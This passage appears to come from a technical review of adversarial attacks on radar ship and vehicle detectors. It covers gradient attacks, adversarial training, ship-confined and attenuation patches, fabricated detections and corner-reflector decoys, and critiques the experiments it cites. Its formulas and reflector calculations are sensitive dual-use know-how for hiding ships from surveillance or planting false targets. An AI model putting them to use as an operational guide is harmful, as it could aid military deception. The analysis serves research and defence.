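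Judging by the linear example, the gradient probably accounts for most of the attack's effect. The best of 1,000 random patterns would typically lower $z$ by about 0.45, compared with 4.9 for the gradient. Gao and colleagues do not report the effect of either part alone.

Precision in their results is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of ships found.

| Attack | Precision | Recall | mAP |
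|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.02 | 97.62 | 97.88 |
| Random noise | 93.12 | 93.36 | 93.58 |
| FGSM | 18.65 | 19.12 | 19.21 |
| AdvGAN | 16.53 | 17.12 | 17.32 |
| SI-NI | 15.52 | 15.68 | 16.12 |
| TIM | 14.32 | 14.65 | 14.87 |
| NAA | 11.27 | 11.83 | 11.86 |

AdvGAN trains a second network to produce the perturbations. SI-NI carries momentum from one step to the next and combines gradients from copies of the image at several brightness scales. TIM blurs the gradient, which helps the perturbation work on models other than the one used to compute it.

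A fall from 97.88 to 11.86 is far too large to be chance. It is also plausible, since a vanishing attack on photographs reduced YOLOv3's mAP almost to zero. The ranking of the attacks is much less certain, because NAA leads TIM by only 2.8 points. A fifth of SSDD is 232 images with roughly 490 ships, so each recall figure near 12 percent has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

With recall at 11.83 percent and precision at 11.27 percent, the detector reported about 105 boxes for every 100 ships, almost the same number as before the attack. About 93 of those boxes were wrong, or roughly two per image. The low recall probably does not mean that 88 percent of the ships were hidden, because an attack that mostly made ships vanish would leave far fewer boxes. Either the detector missed most ships and reported a similar number of false ones, or many boxes moved far enough to fail the overlap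 test, in which case each counts as both a miss and a false detection. Gao and colleagues' sample images show both missed ships and boxes that had shifted sharply with the ship still inside, but they do not report how common each was, which is the figure that matters to someone trying to hide a ship.

Precision, recall and mAP are also oddly close in the table, within one point of each other in every row. Precision and recall depend on the confidence threshold, and an attack would normally widen the gap between them. They could agree if the researchers picked, for each attack, the threshold at which the two are equal, but the paper gives no threshold.

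### Perturbation size and data split

Gao and colleagues write that NAA had the lowest "disturbance rate" and that none of the attacks was visible to the naked eye. But they don't give the disturbance rate or the limit on pixel changes, so readers can't tell whether the attacks all had the same limit or whether the random noise was as strong as the other perturbations. Weaker noise could explain some of the gap between 93.58 and 19.21, though the experiment with shuffled perturbations on photographs makes it likely that most of the gap comes from the pattern of the perturbation.

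The FGSM row is also hard to interpret. The paper calls FGSM "infinitely iterated", although its formula has one step. It also describes NAA as weaker than FGSM, but the table shows the opposite. That comparison is probably left over from an earlier version of the work. *Research on an Adversarial Attack Noise Enhancement Data Method*, a 2022 conference paper by four of the same five researchers, describes a related attack on YOLOv3 using SSDD. The mAP was 19.32 under that attack and 19.21 under FGSM, so FGSM was slightly stronger.

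For the attack comparison in the earlier paper, Gao and colleagues trained on 80 percent of SSDD and tested on 20 percent, the same proportions as the dataset's recommended split of 928 training and 232 test images. The recommended split assigns images by the last digit of the file number, but neither paper states how Gao and colleagues assigned theirs. If crops from the same harbour were in both the training and test sets, the clean score would be too high.

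To test how well a detector copes with new images, both papers describe a second split into three parts. One part is for training, a fixed 20 percent is for testing, and the researchers hold back the rest as a substitute for a separate dataset. The 2022 paper puts 40 percent in the training part and the 2023 paper 50 percent, which is 464 images in one case and 580 in the other. Yet three rows of results are the same in both papers to the second decimal:

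| Result in both papers | Precision | Recall | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM attack, test part | 12.12 | 12.23 | 12.36 |
| No attack, held-back part | 78.62 | 78.82 | 79.02 |
| After training on FGSM images, held-back part | 78.63 | 78.83 | 79.03 |

Different training and test images would not produce nine identical figures, so the 2023 paper most likely reused the earlier results. If so, at least one description of the split is wrong for those results. This weakens the claims about generalisation, which compare the new method with the reused rows, but it doesn't affect the fall from 97.88 to 11.86, which seems to come from the simpler split.

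### Does retraining repair the detector?

The usual defense is adversarial training, in which developers add attacked images with the correct boxes to the training data. Gao and colleagues did this and report an mAP of 96.82 after training with NAA images, 96.42 with SI-NI images and 95.94 with FGSM images. Retraining appears to have recovered nearly all the lost accuracy.

But the paper gives no indication that Gao and colleagues computed a new attack against the retrained detector. A perturbation depends on the gradient for one set of parameters. Retraining changes those parameters, so the old perturbation is no longer the most damaging one, and an attacker who knows the new model would compute another. Testing with the old images is closer to a transfer attack, and transfer can be weak even between undefended detectors, as it was between two Faster R-CNN networks on photographs. Gao and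 colleagues could have separated the two explanations by retraining a detector from a new random start on clean images alone and testing it on the old attacked images. If that detector had also scored in the nineties, the high score could not have been attributed to training on attacked images.

The 96.82 may not have been measured on attacked images. The 2022 paper says only that the researchers trained the detector on a mix of attacked and clean images and then tested it. If the test images were clean, the detector lost about a point of accuracy on clean images, and the experiment did not measure its resistance to attack.

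The held-back images were clean, because Gao and colleagues write that this part of the data always stays unchanged. On these images, mAP rose from 79.02 without defensive training to 84.58 with NAA images and 79.03 with FGSM images. If the split is right, the NAA gain is useful for someone short of radar data, but it was measured on images that hadn't been attacked.

A proper defence has to keep up with the attack. Li and colleagues write the training problem as

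$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \max_{\varepsilon\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\varepsilon,\,y)\Big]$$

In adversarial training, the inner part is the attacker's search, and the outer part adjusts the detector's parameters to reduce the damage. The program has to repeat the search throughout training because the parameters keep changing. With $K$ attack steps for each update, this can make training about ten times slower. Li and colleagues shorten training by averaging the parameter gradients from the search and making one update from the average. They also attack whichever loss is larger, classification or location.

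They tested the method on SSDD, SAR-Ship-Dataset and AIR-SARShip, a set of 21 images of 3,000 by 3,000 pixels. They report gains in average precision of 8, 10 and 17 percentage points over "traditional" data augmentation, which enlarges a training set with altered copies of its images. The table shows the average mAP50 of four detectors.

| Training method | SSDD | SAR-Ship-Dataset | AIR-SARShip |
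|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's built-in augmentation | 89 | 85 | 74 |
| Average of eight other augmentations | 85 | 83 | 72 |
| Best of those eight | 91 | 88 | 79 |
| Adversarial training | 93 | 93 | 89 |

The published gains are relative to the second row, which includes methods that lowered scores. One of them, cutmix, which pastes part of one image into another, scored 57 on AIR-SARShip. Against the best of the eight methods, the gains are 2, 5 and 10 points. RetinaNet did better on SSDD with mixup, which blends pairs of images, than with adversarial training (97 versus 95). Still, adversarial training raised the average on all three datasets, and most on the one with the largest images.

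None of these scores measures robustness, because Li and colleagues do not report attacking the trained detectors. Accuracy on clean images depends on the loss at the image itself, while robustness depends on the highest loss within the allowed distance of it. In the linear example, suppose better training raises the ship's score $z$ from 2 to 3 without changing the size of the weights. Confidence on the clean image rises from 0.88 to 0.95. The same attack still subtracts 4.9 from the score, which reduces confidence to 0.13, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 no longer reports the ship. A robust detector would need a larger margin relative to its weights, and testing on clean images can't show whether it has one.

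The way Li and colleagues handle batch normalisation is another reason for doubt. Batch normalisation layers rescale the values inside a network according to their typical mean and spread. Because attacked images have different statistics from clean ones, the method keeps two versions of these layers during training, one for each kind of image. At prediction time it uses only the clean version. This is sensible if the aim is accuracy on ordinary images, but without the layers fitted to attacked images, the detector may resist attacks less well than it did in training.

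Researchers in neighbouring fields do attack their defended models. *ARMOR* (2026) defines the robustness of SAR chip classifiers as accuracy under PGD with a stated perturbation limit. For detectors on ordinary photographs, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) plots mAP against the number of attack steps, which shows whether a detector that withstands a short attack also withstands a longer one. *Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness* (2025) reports substantial gains in mAP under PGD on photographs and on DIOR, a set of optical aerial images. Adversarial training can therefore probably help a radar detector too, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

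A defence that works against one attack may not work against another. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) describes an attack that warps a SAR chip instead of adding noise to it. The attack still succeeded 62.95 percent of the time against a classifier trained on PGD examples. It succeeded 78.60 percent of the time against JPEG compression, a defence that takes less computation.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Optimal Adversarial Sample Generation Method in SAR ATR* (Su, Quan and Cai, 2025), published in the April 2026 issue of the *Journal of Radars*, attacks classifiers that identify military vehicles, although it reports results for Faster R-CNN, DETR and YOLOv10, which are normally used as detectors. ATR stands for automatic target recognition, and the main data are the ten vehicle classes of MSTAR.

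Su and colleagues wanted perturbations that fool a classifier while staying inconspicuous. They used the three detectors to find the point at which a perturbation becomes noticeable, and the table gives the best compromise they found with each detector. LPIPS measures how different two images look and is zero when they are identical.

| Inspecting network | Perturbation factor | LPIPS | Classifier accuracy under attack |
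|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.0452 | 0.570 | 12.37% |
| DETR | 0.0330 | 0.431 | 25.19% |
| YOLOv10 | 0.0310 | 0.407 | 28.81% |

YOLOv10 was the hardest network to get altered images past. To evade it, Su and colleagues had to use a smaller perturbation, and the classifier then identified more than twice as many vehicles correctly as it did when the images had to evade Faster R-CNN. If the perturbation factor is a fraction of the full brightness range, 0.0310 is about 8 grey levels out of 255. Because the study used the detectors to spot altered images, it does not measure how many ships or vehicles a detector would miss. It does suggest that an operator could defend a ship detector by training another network to check for altered images first.

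Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) come somewhat closer to attacking detectors in *A Multi-Objective Optimization Method in the Frequency Domain*. They treat the SAR image as a sum of regular waves and alter only one, which adds a faint ripple to the whole picture. With so few values to choose, the attacker can search for effective ones without the model's gradients. Altered images of the T-62, a Soviet tank, made two classifiers choose a wrong label with confidences of at least 90.39 and 71.43 percent, compared with at least 44.28 percent for YOLO models. The altered images were more than 99 percent similar to the originals. Although YOLO models can detect objects, the paper reports that they mislabeled vehicles, not that they missed them. Their lower confidence may mean that they were harder to fool, or only that they tend to give lower confidences.

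Recent work on SAR detectors has moved toward perturbations confined to the target. In a 2026 ship experiment, for example, Zhang and colleagues tested a patch and compared it only with other patches. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied an image-wide gradient attack to a SAR detector and counted the missed targets in full scenes.

Computing power would not prevent such an attack. A scene of 24,000 by 16,000 pixels makes 2,301 half-overlapping tiles, so ten steps need 23,010 gradients, which at an assumed tenth of a second each take about 38 minutes. The overlap makes the attack less efficient, because most pixels then belong to four tiles, and a change that raises the loss in one may lower it in another. The attacker would have to add up the gradients from all the tiles $k$ that contain a pixel before taking the sign:

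$$x' = x + \rho\,\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{k}\nabla_x L_k(\theta, x, y)\Big)$$

To do that, the attacker has to know where the operator's software cuts the scene. Attacks that perturbed whole crops of vehicle images lost much of their effect when the images were cropped differently, but it is unknown how much a ship detector would recover if the scene were cut on a different grid.

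## What happens when the perturbation is confined to the ship?

An attacker may have some influence over how their own ship looks on radar, but has almost none over the sea around it. Several researchers have therefore confined the perturbation to the target. If $m$ is a mask that equals 1 on the pixels the attacker may change and 0 everywhere else, the altered image is

$$x' = x + m\odot\varepsilon$$

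where $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. This leaves the attacker very few pixels. An average ship's box fills less than 2 percent of an image even in the small-tile datasets, and part of every box is water.

How much the attack weakens when it is confined to the ship depends on which parts of the image the detector uses. A detector that used only the hull would be as vulnerable as before, but a network also uses the surroundings, such as a wake or the bright streaks beside a strong reflector. *SRAW-Attack* describes SAR recognition networks as relying too much on background regions, though that work concerns classifiers. If detectors do the same, a confined attack leaves some of the evidence for the ship unchanged.

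Confining the perturbation to the ship may also make the attack less transferable to other models. In *Transferability Analysis of Adversarial Examples in CNN-based SAR Image Classification*, Kim, Han and colleagues warn that a perturbation focused only on the target can overfit the surrogate, the stand-in model on which the attacker computes it, and then work poorly against the real model.

Few confined attacks target SAR detectors. The two covered here are RaLP (2024) and the adversarial attenuation patch (2026), which appears to be the only such attack from the past two years. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) also attack detectors in *Conditional Random Field-Based Adversarial Attack Against SAR Target Detection*, using a statistical model that relates each pixel to its neighbours.

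### RaLP: a perturbation sized to the ship

Duan and colleagues, who published region-adaptive local perturbation (RaLP) in 2024, saw two obstacles to using ordinary local attacks on radar images. Speckle keeps changing, which makes it hard for a perturbation to stay effective, and a perturbation of fixed size fits some ships badly.

Speckle is multiplicative, so the recorded brightness is $x = r\,s$, where $r$ is the average brightness of that patch of surface and $s$ is a random factor with a mean of 1. If the processor averages $N$ independent looks, the standard deviation of $s$ is $1/\sqrt{N}$. With four looks, a pixel with an average brightness of 120 has a standard deviation of 60. A perturbation of 8 is small by comparison, and a gradient computed on one image will depend partly on speckle that won't appear in the next. RaLP filters the speckle before generating the perturbation.

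Peng and colleagues' speckle variant attack on SAR classifiers rebuilds the background speckle in every round so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one noise pattern.

Either approach should help most when the perturbation has to work on a new image of the same ship. If the attacker edits one file and then runs the detector on it, the grain is the same as when the attacker designed the perturbation, so fitting the perturbation to that grain is an advantage. Tests of the filter also need a separate control on unattacked images, because smoothing a radar image can by itself change a detector's score.

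A patch of fixed size doesn't fit ships of different sizes. A patch of 35 by 35 pixels matches the average bounding box in SSDD, but 82 percent of it would lie outside a 15 by 15 box, and it would cover only a quarter of a 70 by 70 box. RaLP instead fits the perturbation to each object. Meng and colleagues had earlier taken a similar approach against classifiers. Their method, TRPG, finds the object's outline by segmentation and concentrates the perturbation inside it.

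Duan and colleagues report that RaLP reduced the detection accuracy of YOLOv3 by 29.0 percent on SSDD, 29.9 percent on SAR-Ship-Dataset and 32.3 percent on AIR-SARShip. If these are percentage points, a detector that starts at 74 on AIR-SARShip, the average that Li and colleagues found with ordinary training, would end at 42. If they are shares of the original score, it would end at 50. The difference is smaller on SSDD, where a detector that starts at 95 would end at 66 or 67.

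Detection scores fall by similar amounts on three quite different datasets. This is only weak support for the idea that sizing the perturbation to the ship makes the attack more general, because a fixed patch might also have done about equally well on all three. The falls are also much smaller than in Gao and colleagues' image-wide attack, which cut a detector's score from 97.88 to 11.86 on SSDD. Confining the perturbation to the ship probably explains part of the gap, but the detectors and the permitted pixel changes may also have differed.

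### The attenuation patch: only darkening allowed

Zhang, Qin and Wang's adversarial attenuation patch, published in April 2026, takes brightness away from the ship and never adds any. They chose subtraction with electronic jamming in mind, though their experiments edited image files. Call the pattern $\delta$, with a value of zero or more for each pixel. In simplified notation, the subtraction rule is

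$$x' = \max(0,\; x - m\odot\delta)$$

The maximum is there because brightness can't be negative. A pixel with a value of 5 can lose at most 5, so the pattern changes dark water very little and has most of its effect on the bright hull.

Without a further limit, the search would have a trivial answer, which is to subtract the whole ship. No detector can find a ship that has been erased from the image. The attenuation patch therefore has an energy constraint. In signal processing, energy means the sum of squared values, so a standard form of the problem is

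$$\max_{\delta\ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[L\big(\theta,\; x-m\odot t(\delta),\; y\big)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j \delta_j^2 \le E$$

where $E$ is the energy limit and $t$ is a random transformation drawn from a set $T$, such as a small shift, rotation or change of scale.

The limit applies to the sum of the squared pixel changes, so a large change to one pixel can use as much energy as a small change to many. Darkening 900 pixels by 8 grey levels each uses an energy of $900\times 8^2 = 57{,}600$, and so does darkening a single pixel by 240. Erasing a ship with 300 bright pixels, each 150 levels above the sea, would take 6.75 million, about 117 times as much. An attack that hides ships within a small energy limit is more impressive than one that needs a large limit, so a miss rate means little if the energy isn't reported with it.

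Averaging over random transformations, $\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}$, makes the search less likely to choose a pattern that works only in one exact position. Suppose one pattern lowers a ship's score by 4 when perfectly aligned but has no effect when shifted a pixel left or right, while another lowers the score by 2.5 in all three positions. The average reductions are 1.3 and 2.5, so the search chooses the second pattern. If the ship's score starts at 2 and the detector reports anything above zero, the second pattern hides the ship in all three positions, while the first hides it only when perfectly aligned.

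A program can solve such a problem by repeating a small update. It draws $n$ transformations $t_1,\dots,t_n$, averages the gradients, takes a step of size $\alpha$, and brings the pattern back within the limits:

$$\delta_{i+1}=\Pi_E\left(\delta_i+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_\delta L\big(\theta,\; x-m\odot t_k(\delta_i),\; y\big)\right)$$

Here $\Pi_E$ sets negative values to zero and scales the pattern down if its energy exceeds $E$. Since the pattern is subtracted, the gradient with respect to $\delta$ has the opposite sign to the gradient with respect to the image. The pattern therefore grows where darkening the image would impair detection. It stays at zero where only brightening would do so, because it can't add brightness as an ordinary perturbation could.

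Zhang, Qin and Wang tested the patch on small ship tiles with YOLOv5-M, the medium-sized version of a common one-stage detector.

| Measure | Without the patch | With the patch |
|---|---|---|
| mAP50 | 97.9 | 37.2 |
| False negative rate | 0.040 | 0.413 |
| False positives per image | 0.043 | 1.021 |

They also report that the patch transferred well to other YOLO models, and that it was hard to see.

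### How much of the effect comes from the pattern?

Ship detectors pick out bright objects on dark water, so darkening a ship by almost any method should make it harder to find. Measuring what the optimised pattern adds would require darkening the same ships by the same amount without it, a control that Zhang, Qin and Wang do not report.

The simplified linear detector from the discussion of image-wide attacks shows how large the difference could be. The unaltered ship again scores 2. Brightness mostly counts as evidence for a ship, so assume that 900 of the 1,225 pixels have a weight of +0.0005 and the other 325 have a weight of −0.0005. The most effective pattern that can only darken pixels darkens the 900 with positive weights and leaves the others unchanged. If it darkens each of the 900 by 8 levels, the results are as follows.

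| Change to the ship | Fall in score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.88 |
| Optimised pattern | 3.60 | 0.17 |
| Same pattern with its pixels shuffled | 1.69 | 0.58 |
| Even darkening with the same energy | 1.97 | 0.51 |

In this example, darkening the ship evenly lowers the detector's score by more than half as much as the optimised pattern does. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would barely report the evenly darkened ship and would miss the one with the optimised pattern. It would miss a slightly fainter ship in both cases. These proportions follow from the assumed weights and are not evidence about YOLOv5-M, but they show that a miss rate of 41.3 percent could occur whether the pattern matters a great deal or only a little.

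Good transfer doesn't show whether the attack works through its pattern or by darkening the ship, though it may be slight evidence for darkening. Every ship detector relies to some extent on ships being bright, so plain darkening should work on all of them. Kim and colleagues expect a finely tuned pattern on the target alone to transfer poorly. YOLO models are also similar in design, so Faster R-CNN or DETR would have been a harder test.

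The increase of nearly one false box per image suggests that the pattern's structure confuses the detector, since dimming a ship evenly should produce fewer boxes. But a shuffled pattern might also add false boxes by breaking a smooth hull into bright fragments, so the increase doesn't show that the optimisation was responsible.

Random transformations are another possible source of false boxes. *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (2025), which tested patches on optical images of ships from the HRSC2016 dataset, warns that varying the background too heavily can cause false detections unrelated to the patch. It applies the variations only to the target regions, which raised the attack's success rate and improved transfer. Repeating the attenuation patch tests with the pattern set to zero would show whether the processing alone creates false boxes.

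The comparison with rival patches has a separate flaw. Zhang, Qin and Wang used the true labels to place their own patch on the ships, but placed the rival patches at random. In a tile of 256 by 256 pixels with one ship in a central box of 35 by 35 pixels, a randomly placed patch the size of the box would touch the box about 10 percent of the time and cover at least half of it about 1.5 percent of the time. The rival patches were therefore mostly tested without touching the ships they were meant to hide.

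The experiment changed the placement and the method together, so it can't show that subtraction is better than the rival methods. It should have tested each patch both on the ships and in random positions. Placing a patch by the true labels is realistic, since a ship's owner knows where the ship is, and some patches, such as DPatch, were designed to work from anywhere in the image. The rivals' scores in random positions would still be useful as a measure of how much an attacker can do without touching the ship.

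The experiment also used only 100 images. If they held 150 ships, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 33 to 49 percent. The rise from 4 percent is much too large to be due to chance, but a lead of a few points over another attack could be. The false alarm rates don't fit a simple count over 100 images, because 0.043 and 1.021 per image would mean 4.3 and 102.1 false boxes. The rates may be averages over several runs or come from a different number of images.

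The paper's text and results table also give different clean scores for the detector, so the fall of 60.7 points in mAP50 is uncertain by that difference. This matters little for a fall this large, but it is a reason to be careful with smaller differences in the same results.

### Why a lower mAP is not concealment

With the patch in place, YOLOv5-M still found 58.7 percent of the ships and missed 41.3 percent. It had missed 4 percent without any attack, so the patch accounts for at most 37.3 percentage points of the misses. False alarms rose about 24-fold.

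The attack would probably have lengthened an analyst's list of detections. If a tile holds two ships on average, the detector reported 1.96 boxes per tile before the attack, nearly all of them correct. Afterwards it reported 2.20, of which 1.17 were correct and 1.02 were false. An attack that succeeded in making ships disappear would have left fewer boxes than before.

The false boxes also explain a large part of the fall in mAP50. A detector that found 58.7 percent of the ships and reported nothing else would score at least 58.7, because each ship it found would count in full, but the actual score was 37.2. If all three measures come from the same tiles, at least 21.5 points of the fall are due to false boxes that ranked above correct ones, not to missed ships.

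Even the false negative rate can overstate concealment, because a ship counts as missed whenever no single box overlaps it well enough. For example, a pattern that darkens the middle of a ship 20 pixels long and 6 wide might lead the detector to put one box on the bow and another on the stern, each 9 pixels long. Each box covers 54 of the ship's 120 pixels, an overlap of 0.45, so both fail the test. The evaluation then records one missed ship and two false alarms, although an analyst would see two detections on the real ship, with centres 110 metres apart (at 10 metres per pixel).

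According to the published figures, with two ships per tile, the patch added an average of 0.75 missed ships and 0.98 false boxes per tile. That is enough new false boxes for every newly missed ship to have one on it. The share of ships that the patch truly hid could therefore be anything from zero, if every newly missed ship has a new false box on it, to about 37 percent, if none does. Counting the ships with no box near them would give the actual share.

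The location of the false boxes matters even more in a wide scene. The attack adds false boxes only where there is a patched ship, so one patched ship would add about one false box, or a little less. If that box is beside the ship, a patrol sent to check it will find the ship anyway. A box far from the ship might send the patrol the wrong way, but a pattern confined to the hull has less influence there.

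RaLP's results have the same ambiguity, with less information to resolve it. A fall of 29 percent in YOLOv3's accuracy could come from missed ships, false boxes, displaced boxes or a mixture. The vanishing attack that Chow and colleagues built for photographs aimed only to make the detector miss objects.

*The Vanishing Truth Patch* (2026) applies the narrower aim to aerial images and measures how often the patch conceals objects. It adapts the patch to the object's scale, as RaLP does with its perturbation, and reports a high concealment rate against YOLOv3 and two sizes of YOLOv5 on MAR20, a collection of optical images of military aircraft. Aircraft photographed from above have edges, colours and markings that a patch can exploit, so the rate shouldn't be expected to hold for radar images of ships, although the same measure would work just as well for them.

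Concealment also depends on how many false alarms the operator will tolerate. The 41.3 percent miss rate comes with about one false box per tile. To get back to the original 0.043 false boxes per tile, an operator would have to raise the confidence threshold, and the detector would then probably miss more ships, including some whose confidence the patch had lowered without hiding them. An operator with time to check extra reports could lower the threshold and recover some of the missed ships. In the linear example, the evenly darkened ship has a confidence of 0.51, so it is barely detected at a threshold of 0.5 and missed at 0.6. To compare attacks fairly, researchers would have to plot the miss rate against false alarms across all thresholds, with and without the patch.

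## How can a detector be made to report ships or vehicles that are not there?

The attenuation patch that Zhang and colleagues tested produced false boxes as a side effect. An attacker can also create false targets deliberately in three ways. A pattern added to the image file can make the detector report the pattern as an object, a metal reflector can return an echo as bright as a ship's, and a transmitter can send the radar a false echo. Researchers developed the pattern method on photographs. Armed forces have used reflectors for decades against radars that did not use neural networks.

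### A pattern that the detector reports as an object

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPatch*, pasted a small square into photographs and optimised its pixels until the detector reported the square. If $A(x,s,P)$ is the image $x$ with patch $P$ pasted at position $s$, the targeted version of their attack solves

$$\hat P=\arg\min_P\;\mathbb{E}_{x,s}\big[L(A(x,s,P);\,y_t,\,B_t)\big]$$

where $y_t$ is the label the attacker wants, $B_t$ is the box around the patch, and $L$ is the detector's ordinary training loss. The network stays fixed, and the patch changes until the output matches a list with one entry, the patch itself. Because the real objects aren't on that list, every box on a real object raises the loss. A targeted DPatch therefore fabricates one object and suppresses all the others. The untargeted version has no false label and simply maximises the loss on the true boxes.

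The test images came from Pascal VOC 2007, a photo collection with 20 kinds of object. The patches in the table measured 20 or 40 pixels on a side.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN, mAP | YOLO, mAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.10 | 65.70 |
| Untargeted | 2.90 | 0.00 |
| Targeted | 0.98 | 1.85 |
| Computed on the other detector | 1.72 | 0.02 |
| Untargeted, computed on another photo collection | 28.00 | 24.34 |

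(The 0.00 for YOLO is probably a slip, since the 20 scores behind it average 3.4.)

These figures mostly measure suppression. The targeted patch for Faster R-CNN imitated a television, and a false television lowers only the television score, so the sharp fall in the other 19 scores means that the detector lost or misplaced real objects. The evidence for fabrication is weaker. It consists of four sample photographs in which Faster R-CNN reported only a television, each time with a probability of at least 0.997. When the patch imitated a bicycle, the detector gave it the intended label but drew the box inaccurately, which would matter to someone trying to plant a ship of believable size. The choice of label also mattered. After equal training, a "cow" patch cut mAP to 0.38, but a "boat" patch cut it only to 33.50.

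*On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) points out a serious flaw in DPatch, which never limited its pixel values to the range an image can hold, so the patched pictures were not valid images. This may also explain why the patches transferred surprisingly well between detectors, because values that no camera could produce might disrupt any network. But fabricating detections does not depend on this flaw. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), a survey, credits the stop sign experiments of Song and colleagues with both a disappearance attack and a "creation attack" in the physical world.

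An experiment of this kind on radar images would need a simple baseline, such as copying the pixels of a real ship onto empty water. That should also produce a detection, so an attacker who can edit the file doesn't have to optimise anything. Optimisation is useful only if the pattern must be inconspicuous or the attacker can't set the pixels freely.

Hardening a detector may force an attacker to use more conspicuous patterns that resemble the false object. *LipSSD* (2026) describes a version of the SSD detector with a limit on how fast its output can change as the image changes. The perturbations that made ordinary SSD report false cars and runways were mostly shapeless, while those that succeeded against the hardened version looked more like parts of cars and runways. The comparison rests on example pictures, as the paper acknowledges, so it may not hold generally.

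### Why brightness is easier to add than to remove

On the water, the attacker can't set pixels and has to change the echo. Adding to it takes only metal. Three metal plates at right angles, like the corner of a box, send a radar pulse back the way it came. The strength of an echo is usually given as a radar cross-section, the area of an idealised object that would return the same echo by scattering everything it intercepts equally in all directions. For a corner of three triangular plates, the textbook peak value is

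$$\sigma_{\max}=\frac{4\pi a^4}{3\lambda^2}$$

where $a$ is the length of the edges that meet at the corner and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. With 1-metre edges and Sentinel-1's wavelength of about 5.5 centimetres, the result is about 1,385 square metres, although the object itself would fit on a small table.

The sea's echo in the same resolution cell is much weaker than the reflector's. Assume that each square metre of sea has a radar cross-section of 0.01 square metres in light wind and 0.1 in strong wind. The real values depend on wind, viewing angle and polarisation. The sea in a cell of 20 by 22 metres, or 440 square metres, then has a total cross-section of 4.4 square metres in light wind and 44 in strong wind, so the reflector is about 315 or 31 times as bright as the water around it. The reflector's cross-section grows with the fourth power of its edge length. With a 30-centimetre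 edge, it is only 11 square metres, a quarter of the sea's in strong wind.

The reflector also does not need precise positioning to be bright. With a sea echo of 4.4 square metres, the combined echo stays between about 1,230 and 1,550 square metres, whether the two echoes add up or partly cancel.

Removing a ship's echo, for example by absorbing it, is harder. Li and Chen (2023), in *Electromagnetic Scattering Characteristics and Radar Identification of Sea Corner Reflectors*, describe a decoy with a cross-section of 2,000 to 3,000 square metres at wavelengths of about 3 centimetres, and compare it to a frigate. If a frigate with a cross-section of 2,500 square metres absorbed 90 percent of its echo, 250 square metres would remain. Spread over six cells, that is about 42 square metres per cell, still nearly ten times the sea's echo in light wind and about equal to it in strong wind.

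The other way is to cancel the echo with a signal of equal strength and opposite phase. If the phase is wrong by an angle $\phi$, the share of the original energy that remains is

$$4\sin^2(\phi/2)$$

A phase error of 10 degrees leaves 3 percent of the ship's reflected energy. At 60 degrees all of it remains, and at 180 degrees the ship is four times as bright as before. Because the pulse travels both ways, 60 degrees corresponds to a distance error of one twelfth of a wavelength, or less than 5 millimetres. A ship moves much farther than that with every sea wave, and it has many reflecting points, each with its own phase.

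### What a reflector lacks

A reflector gives the radar one bright point, while a ship has many spread along its hull. Li and Chen report that measured ships had more separate reflecting points and greater length along the line of sight than a pair of inflatable reflectors. A detector can use this difference only if the resolution is fine enough. In a Sentinel-1 image, a 200-metre cargo ship spans about ten cells, so one reflector would be a poor imitation. A 20-metre fishing boat fills about one cell, so neither it nor the reflector has a visible shape. For vehicles, the difference is much larger in fine images, because a tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide covers about 270 cells at a resolution of 0.3 metres.

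A moving ship also leaves a wake, which can be much larger than the ship. A moored reflector leaves no wake, but neither does a ship at anchor. On land, a tall object blocks the slanting radar beam and casts a dark shadow whose length depends on the object's height, so a small reflector casts a small shadow. Shadows are of little help over calm water, which is already dark.

Polarisation can help distinguish a corner reflector from a ship even when the target fills a single cell. In Li and Chen's simulations, the reflectors returned far more energy in the polarisation the radar had sent than in the other. But Paolo and colleagues found that ships usually stand out from the sea better in Sentinel-1's horizontal image, which records the polarisation the satellite did not send. A reflector should therefore look bright in the vertical image and relatively faint in the horizontal one. A network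 that receives both images could learn this difference, provided its training data included reflectors.

Researchers have also begun to combine reflectors with optimisation. *SAIPAS* (2025) describes simulations in which small corner reflectors fool SAR target classifiers, rather than detectors, from many directions. Each reflector faces only some directions, so the standard set-up uses four, each 0.3 metres in size. Ruan, Cui and Mao (2024), in *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition*, found that existing methods basically alter two-dimensional images, even those that borrow from the physics of radar scattering.

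### Reflector decoys in war

Navies have used floating reflectors since the Falklands War of 1982, according to Li and Chen. The frigate-like decoy was a British inflatable from the mid-1980s, which the US Navy adopted and used in the 1991 Gulf War. British warships carry a later model, and American destroyers carry a version of it. These decoys are meant to mislead the radar seekers of anti-ship missiles. If a seeker cannot separate the ship from a nearby reflector, it steers toward a point between them. This record shows that reflectors can resemble ships to some radars, but a seeker has seconds to select a target and does not search a satellite image for ships.

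Reflectors can create a false object in satellite SAR images, though in the best-documented case, from Ukraine, the object was a bridge and not a ship or vehicle. In the summer of 2022, radar images seemed to show a pontoon bridge under construction beside a damaged rail bridge near Kherson, but optical satellite images showed that there was no such bridge. The War Zone's *Russia Is Building ‘Ghost Bridges’ With Radar Reflectors In Ukraine* identified rows of pyramid-shaped reflectors in the water at the rail bridge and the nearby road bridge, both in satellite pictures and in the background of a video of a ferry crossing.

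Russia had also moored two barges covered in reflectors beside the Kerch Bridge to Crimea around 29 June 2022. *Russia Deploys Unusual Decoys To Protect Strategic Bridge To Crimea*, an open-source analysis, says they were targets from naval exercises, now apparently used to confuse missiles. According to *Russia Removes 2 Radar Decoys Protecting Kerch Bridge*, they disappeared between 5 and 10 September, and the rockets Ukraine was firing did not use radar seekers. Naval News' *New Technology Sees Through Russian Attempt to Hide Ships from Ukraine* reports general agreement that such barges had not worked.

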